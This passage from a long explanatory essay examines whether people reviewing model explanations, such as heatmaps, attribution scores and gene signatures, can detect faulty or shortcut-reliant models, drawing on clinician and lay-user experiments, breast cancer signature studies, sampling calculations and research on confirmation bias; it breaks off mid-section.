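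Adebayo and colleagues describe all three methods as ineffective for the uninformed participants, but with SmoothGrad or TCAV, this group rated the normal model one point higher than the faulty one. The description is fair if a reviewer has to reject a bad model without another model to compare it with. SmoothGrad and TCAV might still have given some help to a reviewer choosing between two models.

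Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, only those given TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. One likely reason is that TCAV attaches a score to a named concept, whereas someone reading a heatmap has to work out what the bright patch means. The warning did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad. Warned participants who saw no model explanations rated the faulty model above the normal one.

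This study has several limits. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and people don't feel much responsibility for approving a dog classifier. The researchers tested only images, and they left out LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion. The last two were the most helpful methods in Colin and colleagues' wolf experiment. SmoothGrad also helped there, but that experiment asked people to predict a network's answers, which is a different task from deciding whether something is wrong.

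### Bright bones on a chest X-ray

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan published the other large experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. Its participants were closer to the people who would use such a model, as they were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each clinician read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

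Two cases came without AI, and the clinicians' baseline accuracy on them was 73.0%. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random 226 of the 457 clinicians also got heatmaps with the predictions. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

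The heatmaps therefore recovered 2.3 points (the figures above are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The benefit is not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule one out. At the upper end of the interval, the heatmaps would have undone more than half of the damage, and at the lower end they would have made things slightly worse.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the heatmaps shown to clinicians. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap covered the relevant part of the lung. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, the chest bones and the vertebrae, because the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine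 for hospital doctors, that the team had thought these heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions.

To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright areas are bones, conclude that the model is relying on something other than the lungs, and give its prediction less weight. The main result is the accuracy of the final diagnosis, which doesn't show which of these steps failed. Some clinicians may not have looked closely at the heatmap. Others may have seen the bones and assumed that the explanation was imprecise, which is often a reasonable assumption. Some may also have distrusted the model's reasoning but still been swayed by its prediction.

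AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be biased by patient demographics. Many of them may have seen the bones without understanding that they pointed to a fault. According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. This fits with clinicians accepting a prediction that was too high, whatever they thought of the reasons for it.

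If clinicians don't notice the wrong feature, they need a clearer explanation or some training in reading it. If they notice the feature but carry on as before, a clearer explanation won't help, and they need to know what a wrong feature implies and what to do next.

The study is limited because it was an online survey, its participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. The clinicians were also diagnosing patients rather than judging a model, and each saw only three biased predictions. A reviewer who went through fifty heatmaps in a row, many with bright bones, would have a much better chance of noticing the pattern.

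### Later results for and against

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated either experiment in full. In the closest follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the Michigan group (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gave 259 clinicians similar cases. For conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw the wrong predictions. This confirms that wrong predictions make treatment decisions less accurate, but no group received explanations, so the study adds no evidence about heatmaps.

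In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) come closer to separating what people notice from what they do, because they asked participants to write down how they thought a model worked. The model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

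Eighty-three people each judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used.

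No participant described the model fully correctly, and only three were partly correct. People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and they trusted it more than people who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, so the study did not test attribution methods. The results do suggest that a reviewer given a lot of accurate but irrelevant information may be worse off than one given less information.

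The best contrary evidence comes from *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), which reports studies of 818 non-experts who saw SHAP, LIME and other displays explaining models that approved or refused loans. Displays with explicit attribution values helped people understand the models and recognise bias. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. In one comparison, explicit displays improved bias detection over implicit ones by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically clear.

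However, the questionnaire asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", which told participants what type of fault to look for, so the review was not blinded. Unfair loan decisions are also an easier case than chest X-rays, because most people would recognise a column with the applicant's sex as a problem, while a bright vertebra needs interpreting.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that its explanation method would expose a model's reliance on coughs to a developer who did not know about it. The researchers added coughs to recordings so that a model for recognising emotions in speech would learn to rely on them. The method located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing, but they did not test whether a person would notice anything wrong. The method also gave the cough some importance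 in a model trained on the original recordings. The researchers think the cough really did affect this model's scores somewhat, which is plausible, but a reviewer would still need to distinguish this model from the one that had learned to rely on coughs.

Several medical studies test whether explanations improve people's work with a model, not whether they expose a bad one. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) includes a medical experiment in which 52 radiologists worked with heatmaps and 61 with predictions alone. The heatmap group averaged 15.4 years of experience and the other group 11.9, a difference that was not significant but could account for part of any advantage the heatmap group showed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain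 scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding SmoothGrad brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found severe overreliance among clinicians who read text explanations. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) found a slight tendency in the same direction, but each group saw only one wrong prediction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that users got worse at spotting language models' wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

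### What a pass is worth

An approval is useful only if faulty models get it less often than sound ones. The experiments above don't provide these two pass rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20% of the models sent for review are faulty, and that reviewers pass 90% of the sound models and 70% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are sound and 720 of these pass. Of the 200 faulty models, 140 pass. The chance that a model is faulty even though it passed is

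$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{140}{140 + 720} \approx 16\%$$

A pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 16%. A rejection is more informative. Reviewers reject 60 faulty and 80 sound models, so a rejected model has a 43% chance of being faulty. If reviewers passed only 10% of the faulty models, a pass would lower the chance of a fault to under 3%.

Adding a second reviewer with the same pass rates lowers the chance that a model that passes is faulty only slightly, if at all. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, 98 faulty and 648 sound models pass both reviews, and the chance falls from 16% to 13%. If both overlook the same faults and reject the same sound models, it stays at 16%.

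## Why does the check become impractical when there are many features?

A reviewer can only object to a feature she has looked at. The physician with eight inputs can consider them all, but an image or a genetic test has thousands, which is too many to look at. Reviewing a sample of cases can miss a rare fault, and correlated features distort the ranked list. With so many candidates, almost any list also contains a feature that an expert can explain.

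### Too much to look at

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. A heatmap makes them manageable by showing them all at once, but it covers only one picture. The collection with the watermarked horses has 9,963 photographs. At ten seconds per heatmap, a reviewer would need almost 28 hours to see one heatmap per photograph, and more than 550 hours to see 20 per photograph, one for each kind of object the classifier looks for.

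A model trained on genetic data may use one gene only when another is active, which a separate score for each gene doesn't show. To find these cases, a reviewer would have to check pairs of genes. A table of 20,000 genes contains 20,000 × 19,999 / 2, or about 200 million, pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take more than six years without a break.

People can also hold only a few things in mind while judging a model. In *Model Review*, Menzies (2023) bases his argument for smaller models on a theory of expertise in which short-term memory holds as few as four to seven items. Experts manage because they recognise familiar patterns quickly. When a model is too big for this, people follow cues to the parts that seem most important and can miss the rest. A list of top-ranked features is one such cue.

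### How many cases a reviewer needs to see

Suppose that a fault is visible in a share *p* of the cases, for example because that share of the X-rays has a hospital's tag. If the reviewer picks *n* cases at random, the chance that none of them shows the fault is

$$(1-p)^n$$

When *p* is 1%, 50 checks miss the fault about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, she needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} = 299$$

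The reviewer also has to notice the fault when she sees it. If she notices it only half the time, *p* is effectively 0.5% and she needs 598 checks. The experiments on unknown faults suggest that a reviewer without a hint may notice it less often than that.

| Cases that show the fault | Chance that 50 checks miss it | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting it | Checks if she notices it half the time |
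|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

By the same formula, if she checks 50 cases and finds no fault, she can rule out with 95% confidence only faults that are visible in more than about 6% of cases. This assumes she would notice a fault every time it was visible.

Experts rarely have time for 299 careful judgements. Menzies and Lustosa (2024), in *Streamlining Software Reviews*, estimate that experts who have to justify their decisions manage 10 to 20 an hour, and they plan for as few as 40 to 80 a month. At that monthly rate, 299 checks take about four to seven months and 598 take up to fifteen. One panel they cite worked more slowly, taking nine hours to judge 60 examples. Glancing at a heatmap is much faster, but the reviewer is more likely to overlook something.

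The formula assumes a random sample. If the developers choose representative predictions, as Ribeiro and colleagues propose, they will favour features that matter in many cases and may be less likely to find a rare fault than if they had sampled at random. Picking unusual cases could work better, provided that the fault makes a case look unusual.

Rarity doesn't explain every oversight. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the photographer's tag, so anyone who looked at ten of them at random had an 89% chance of seeing the tag at least once. Either hardly anyone looked at the horse pictures as a group, or people saw the tag and didn't think it mattered.

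### When features are copies of each other

Suppose a laboratory reports the same kidney test in ten almost identical columns, and the model uses their average. For one patient, the test raises the predicted risk by 20 percentage points. SHAP divides this equally among the columns, so each gets 2 points. Age adds only 3 points but comes first in the list, so a reviewer who reads only the first entry will think the model depends mainly on age.

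Shuffling the values of one column at a time doesn't help, because the other nine columns still contain the test result and the predictions barely change. Each column therefore seems unnecessary, although the model would do much worse if all ten were removed. Training might also have put all the weight on a single column, which would then get the full 20 points. If the developers train the model again, the weight may go to another copy. The reviewer would then see a different list for each model, even though the two make nearly the same predictions.

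Correlation between features can also make the direction of an effect look wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues used a model of New York apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. A buyer would expect an apartment with more rooms to cost more. But the model also counts bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, so the weight describes only what an extra room adds when these stay the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have mistaken this weight for an error.

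In the kidney example, the developers can solve the problem by adding up the ten scores and showing the test as one entry, but they have to know which columns belong together. That is easy for ten copies of a laboratory test, but hard when thousands of columns are all loosely related, as in breast cancer data.

### Seventy genes, or seventy others

Cancer researchers measure how active thousands of genes are in a tumour and look for a *signature*, a set of genes whose activity predicts how the patient will fare. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a signature of 70 genes that predicted whether a patient's breast cancer would spread within five years. Other groups found signatures that also worked but shared hardly any genes with it. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common.

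The research groups had studied different patients with different equipment, which could have explained the mismatch. To rule this out, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, reanalysed only van 't Veer's data, with van 't Veer's method. They ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with the outcome in 77 patients. They built one classifier from the top 70 genes, another from the next 70, and so on, and tested them on 19 other patients. Seven of the other classifiers predicted as well as the one built from the top 70, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770.

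A test on 19 patients can't detect small differences between classifiers, but Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 other divisions of the patients. In more than 70% of them, at least one lower group did as well as the top group.

The top 70 also changed with the choice of patients. Any two groups of 77 out of 96 patients have at least 58 patients in common, but their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. For groups drawn independently, Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated an overlap of 12.2 genes. The lists differed because 1,234 genes were related to survival, many of them about equally strongly. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and chance moved a correlation by about 0.1, which was enough to change the ranking.

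The lower groups contained many genes with a known role in cancer. IL-6 (rank 502) helps tumour cells survive, EZH2 (rank 92) makes cancers more aggressive, and BIN1 (rank 477) suppresses tumours. Ein-Dor and colleagues list these genes to show that researchers shouldn't look for drug targets only among the top 70. The list also shows that a reviewer could easily be satisfied with any of these groups, since an oncologist would find familiar names in each.

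If an expert can connect 5% of all genes with cancer, a list of 70 random genes will contain 3.5 such genes on average and has a 97% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>70</sup>) of containing at least one.

### Laughter, defeated mice and breast cancer

*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) examines a common argument in cancer research. Researchers study a mechanism in animals or cell cultures, derive a gene expression signature from it, show that the signature predicts patients' survival, and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

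Venet and colleagues tried this with three signatures that have nothing to do with cancer. One recorded the effect of laughing after a meal on blood cells, another the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice, and the third the part of the body that skin cells came from. All three were significantly associated with survival in a group of 295 breast cancer patients. They then tested far more genes and gene sets on the same patients:

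| What they tested | Share associated with survival (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|
| Single genes | 26% |
| 1,890 gene sets from all fields of biomedicine | 67% |
| Random gene sets of the same sizes | 77% |
| Random sets of more than 100 genes | over 90% |
| Random sets of 714 or 1,345 genes | 100% |

"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the published signatures, 28 did not predict outcome significantly better than the random sets, and 11 predicted it worse than the median random set.

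Most of this comes from *proliferation*, the rate at which the tumour's cells divide, which doctors have used for decades to predict the course of breast cancer. To measure it, Venet and colleagues identified the 131 genes whose activity most closely tracked that of the gene for PCNA, a protein that surrounds DNA and helps copy it, in healthy tissue from 27 organs. They used the median activity of these genes as an index, then subtracted the part of each gene's activity in the tumours that the index predicted. The signatures lost most of their association with survival, though a few remained strongly associated. When they randomly swapped the index values between patients before subtracting, the associations remained, so the subtraction itself had not damaged the data.

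The more closely a published signature followed the index, the better it predicted survival (R² = 0.9). In the tumours, 58% of all genes correlated with the index. Some researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by removing the known cell-division genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues did this with a stem-cell signature and found that the remaining genes still followed the index far more closely than genes in general. Adding up the scores of correlated features would be no easier here, because a single group would contain more than half of the genes.

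Proliferation is in effect a hidden variable that thousands of columns reflect. Venet and colleagues compare it to national wealth, which raises both life expectancy and the number of television sets per household. They stress that they have not shown that proliferation drives breast cancer, and that a signature can be clinically useful whatever explains its success.

Three later papers limit how far these results apply. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures predicted only weakly. Their hazard ratios, which compare death rates between the two groups of patients that a signature separates, were 1.8 to 2.4, while the median for the 47 published signatures was 3.8 in the same patients. This is a fair objection to the laughter and mouse signatures. The paper also objects that Venet and colleagues tested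 these three on a single group of patients, whereas a genuine signature should work in several. But Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison on a second group, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. A signature that only reflects proliferation could also work in several groups, since tumours proliferate in all of them.

According to *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, when an empirical p-value is used, published cancer signatures are more significant than random ones, and most random ones are not significant. This disagrees with Venet and colleagues less than it seems to, because they also reject the ordinary p-value, and about 40% of the published signatures in their data beat 95% of the random sets.

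Breast cancer may also be an extreme case. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of over 5 million random signatures for pancreatic cancer. Only 1,138 were significant in three groups of patients, and none of these remained significant in a fourth group after correction for the number of tests.

None of these studies asked experts to rate the gene lists, so the claim that experts would approve nearly all of them is an inference. It is a fairly safe inference for breast cancer, because researchers had published signatures of stem cells, wound healing, oxygen shortage and many other mechanisms, each with a biological rationale. Most of these signatures predicted no better than random genes.

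### What people miss when they can see the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether these problems disappear when a model is simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weight of every feature, and others saw only the prediction. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could make a difference.

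The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment much too high. Participants saw this apartment at the end of the first experiment, and those who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with all prices divided by ten to match the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

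In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights then made no difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that making their own estimates first had led people to notice the odd apartments, and that the numbers on the screen had distracted people in the earlier experiments. To test this, the fourth experiment showed some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights did worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who got it.

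The number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistake, and the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so two visible weights were enough to distract people. In the first two experiments, though, people who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. This is weaker evidence, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance.

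The participants were members of the public pricing individual apartments, and nobody asked them to approve or reject the model. People who are looking for a fault may benefit from seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues benefited themselves, since they designed the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing how much each bathroom added to the model's predicted price.

Adding a warning about unusual cases takes little effort, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. But that model would have to pick up what makes a case unusual. This is easy when a bedroom count doesn't fit the bathroom count, but an X-ray from another hospital may look ordinary.

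### Viewing heatmaps in groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, to reduce how much a reviewer has to look at by sorting heatmaps into groups. The software computes a heatmap for every picture of one kind of object, compares the heatmaps, and calculates a series of numbers (eigenvalues) from their similarities. A large gap in this series suggests that the heatmaps fall into clearly separate groups. The reviewer then looks at a few examples from each group.

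For the horse classifier, the software found four groups. The heatmaps marked the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the photographer's tag in the remaining two, one with upright pictures and one with wide pictures. A reviewer would see the tag even if she looked at only one picture from each group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used SpRAy to find the padding shortcut in their neural network. The network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the edges of the others. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the heatmaps for one group of aeroplane pictures were hottest over the padding. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed that it relied on the padding.

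Grouping makes a fault easier to find only if the fault's heatmaps form their own group. If only three pictures in a thousand have a tag, their heatmaps may be grouped with the others. A separate group wouldn't form if every horse picture had the tag, because all the heatmaps would look alike. The two groups for the same tag also suggest that the software sorts by where a heatmap is hot, so it is less likely to separate a shortcut such as brightness or blur, which isn't in one particular place in the picture. If the heatmaps mark a watermark only because it is bright, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment, the software will produce a convincing group for a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

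### Ranking cases by overlap with human markings

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare the explanation for each case with a region that people have marked, such as the outline of a mole on a photograph of skin. If *G* is the set of pixels in the marked region and *S* the set that the explanation marks as important, the software calculates three scores:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

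IoU measures how similar the two sets are overall. GTC (*ground truth coverage*) is the share of the region people marked that the explanation also marks, and SC (*saliency coverage*) is the share of the explanation that lies inside the region people marked. If people marked 100 pixels and the explanation marked 80, with 60 pixels in both, IoU is 60/120 = 0.5, GTC is 60/100 = 0.6 and SC is 60/80 = 0.75.

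Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns:

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets are nearly the same (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
| The explanation marks only part of the human region (high SC, low GTC) | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The explanation marks the human region and its surroundings (high GTC, low SC) | Context dependent | Context confusion |
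| The two sets hardly overlap (low IoU) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The reviewer can sort thousands of cases by pattern and start with the suspicious ones. Boggust and colleagues tried this in a 30-minute session with one dermatologist and a melanoma classifier, using LIME explanations. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 82% (the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign moles). In the "sufficient context" cases, the explanations marked skin at the edge of the picture or artefacts that appeared only in the benign images. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few of these cases, but after seeing how many there were, said "I would discard the model."

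In the "context dependent" cases, the explanations marked the mole and some of the surrounding skin. The dermatologist knew that cancer cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a mole, and wondered whether the model had found subtle changes that doctors miss. This is plausible and may be true, but the same model was apparently using irrelevant skin and artefacts in other pictures, and the overlap scores can't show whether it had made a medical discovery or was using a shortcut.

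The session involved only one dermatologist and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the sorting helped. Boggust and colleagues think random pictures might not have revealed the problem or how often it occurred, which is plausible given the sampling calculation.

The method needs marked regions, which real data rarely have. These regions normally show where the object is, but a person might need only a dog's face to recognise the dog, or might also need the ice rink to recognise a hockey puck. The scores also depend on the explanation method. Methods that highlight connected areas tend to score higher than those that highlight scattered pixels, so a reviewer shouldn't compare scores between methods. If the explanation is unfaithful to the model, the scores will be wrong.

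A shortcut inside the marked region is harder to catch. If all the malignant moles came from a camera that made them look redder, a model relying on that redness could have a perfect overlap score. Sorting by overlap would then put the worst cases in the "human aligned" group, which the reviewer has the least reason to inspect.

### Showing a few learned dimensions

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of features instead of the number of cases. They use a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the picture from them. Their networks compressed pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 49,152 input values, into 10 or 32 numbers each. Ideally, each number describes a single property, such as colour or size.

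The software then ranks these numbers by how well they separate the categories. To show the reviewer what a number means, it changes that number step by step, keeps the others fixed and rebuilds the picture each time. In one set of lemon photographs, changing one number made the lemon appear closer or further away. Most close-ups showed bad lemons and most distant shots showed good ones, so a classifier could judge a lemon's quality by the zoom. Müller and colleagues believe that nobody had reported this shortcut before.

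In each of the six collections tested, the shortcut was among the top three learned dimensions. In chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, it was the patient's position. In a collection of faces, it was gender. Heatmaps of the faces marked the hair, forehead and eyes, which looks sensible and does not make the gender shortcut obvious. A learned dimension can therefore reveal a property that has no particular place in the picture, which is an advantage over heatmaps.

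However, the autoencoder learns from the pictures and not from the model under review, so it can show that a shortcut is available in the data, but the developers still have to test whether their model relies on it. Compressing a picture into ten numbers also loses detail, and a small tag in one corner may disappear. Müller and colleagues warn that the result depends on the settings and that one number can mix several properties, especially when a shortcut and the real signal occur together. In the X-rays, for example, the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position. Most of the shortcuts were also known beforehand, so the finding that three dimensions are enough may not hold for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for.

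### Small models and few examples

Menzies would rather shrink the model itself. In software engineering, he has often found that a few variables account for most of a model's predictive power. Two or three attributes were enough to predict defects in some collections of programs, and a median of three predicted how long reported issues took to resolve in 11 projects. A reviewer can hold a model with three inputs in short-term memory, and if the developers use this model instead of a larger one, the reviewer can see everything it relies on.

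He also proposes a way to ask experts fewer questions. The software picks two very different examples and asks the expert which is better. It discards the half of the examples closer to the worse one and repeats with the rest. Since every round halves the examples and requires two judgements, *N* examples take about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *N* judgements, which is fewer than 30 for 10,000 examples. In 31 software case studies, Menzies and Lustosa used a related method that took only 12 to 30 judgements to build models that predict an expert's preferences. These were simulations in which existing data supplied the answers, so they don't show how well real experts would do.

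This works well for finding a good solution, but a reviewer looking for a rare fault could miss it, because whenever the software discards half of the examples, the faulty ones may be among them. Even a random sample of 30 cases has a 74% chance of missing a fault that is visible in 1% of cases. Menzies admits that some data need more examples. Modelling security faults in 28,750 functions of Mozilla's software took 271 examples, which he thinks two analysts could review in a month.

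Plausible stories can also mislead people when the list of features is short. The 70-gene signature was selected from about 25,000 genes, yet seven other lists from the same patients predicted just as well.

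## How do a reviewer's expectations distort the judgement?

A reviewer can find a good reason for almost any list of features, so her judgement depends a lot on what she believed before she saw it. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". In a model review, this bias can affect which cases she opens, what she notices in them, how she reads an unclear highlight and when she decides she has seen enough.

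### Which cases she opens

Peter Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule they had to find. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. A typical student guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard "yes" every time and announced the guess as the answer. The actual rule was that each number had to be larger than the one before, and only six students named it at the first attempt. The others needed to try a set that broke the rule they had guessed, such as 1, 2, 3.

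A reviewer who believes that a model recognises pneumonia, and who therefore opens the X-rays of patients with pneumonia, is doing what Wason's students did. Klayman and Ha (1987) called this a *positive test strategy* in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, and showed that it often makes sense. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the model flags 100 patients, and 80 patients are in both groups. If the reviewer opens the pneumonia cases, 20 out of 100 will contradict her belief, because the model missed them. If she opens the other cases, only 20 out of 900 will. More generally, if a share *p* of the patients has the disease, the model flags the same share, and a share *q* is in both groups, the rates of contradiction are

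$$\frac{p-q}{p} \ \text{(patients with the disease)} \qquad \frac{p-q}{1-p} \ \text{(patients without it)}$$

so she learns more from the patients with the disease whenever *p* is below one half.

The strategy fails if the model flags everyone the reviewer expects and other people as well. Suppose it flags all 100 patients with pneumonia, plus 60 patients without it because they are over 80. (One of the biased models in the University of Michigan's experiment relied on age similarly.) The reviewer can open every pneumonia case without finding a contradiction, just as Wason's students could keep proposing numbers that went up by two. She would easily find the fault if she started from the patients the model flags, since 60 of those 160 don't have pneumonia.

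### What she notices

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a specific question can stop people from seeing something obvious in their data. They gave students invented data on the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. One group had to test three hypotheses, including that women who took more steps had a lower BMI, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against BMI showed a gorilla waving. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times higher in the group without hypotheses (P = 0.034).

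Yanai and Lercher overstate the result when they describe these students as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, because the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If half of the students with hypotheses had found it, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 83% of the others did. The comparison also includes only 33 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The students with hypotheses had more work to do, so some may have skipped the plot to save time.

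In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that a gorilla has nothing to do with health data, and that the experimenters caused the blindness by giving people a distracting task. They mention a similar experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They think the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for anything unusual.

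Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they wanted to test the distraction, and that the gorilla only showed them who had plotted the data. Plotting was also relevant to the students' task. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* points out that data in the shape of a gorilla make any correlation analysis invalid, so students who calculated the correlations without plotting the data got meaningless answers.

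Both sides accept that what people see depends on the question they have in mind. In an expectation check, a reviewer usually asks whether the right features are there, so she can answer "yes, the lungs are highlighted" without looking at the corner with the hospital's tag.

### How she reads an unclear highlight

In another experiment, Yanai and Lercher (2021) asked 171 students whether they expected wealth and happiness to go together. 119 expected a positive correlation and 52 a negative one. All the students then saw the same plot of invented data, in which richer people were less happy overall but happier within each age group. Among the students who had expected a positive correlation, 35% concluded that there was one, compared with 13% of those who had expected a negative one. Either answer was defensible, and the students' expectations influenced which one they chose, but most of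 those who expected a positive correlation did not report one.

Heatmaps are often ambiguous. If the bright area on a chest X-ray covers the edge of a lung and two ribs, a reviewer who trusts the model can say it relies on the lung, while one who distrusts it can say it relies on the ribs. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that even when the bright area is clearly in the wrong place, nobody can tell by looking whether the explanation method has failed or has correctly exposed a fault in the model. The reviewer then has to rely mostly on her earlier opinion of the model.

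People also judge a model more kindly if they like its decisions. In the loan experiments of *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, participants trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan and, to a lesser degree, when they thought it would rightly refuse them one. Participants who held either belief trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more and saw 0.98 standard deviations less bias in it, which are large differences. Some of the difference may arise because people who already trust a model are more likely to think its refusal would be correct.

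### Predicting a model that gives wrong answers

In psychology, *belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that birds can't fly. The argument is just as valid with cats in place of birds, but people reject the bird version more often because they know that birds fly.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that this bias had distorted comparisons of explanation methods. Researchers often test a method by asking people to use its explanations to predict a model's answers. If the model is usually right, people can do well by answering the questions themselves, and researchers credit the explanations. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in their wolf experiment by making the network wrong on half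 of the examples.

González and colleagues used reading-comprehension models, which take a question and a short Wikipedia passage and mark a few words of the passage as the answer. One model was fairly accurate, and they trained another to always mark the first place where the question's last word appeared in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, this second model should answer "recorded". They also ran both models on passages with an added sentence that tends to mislead models but not people.

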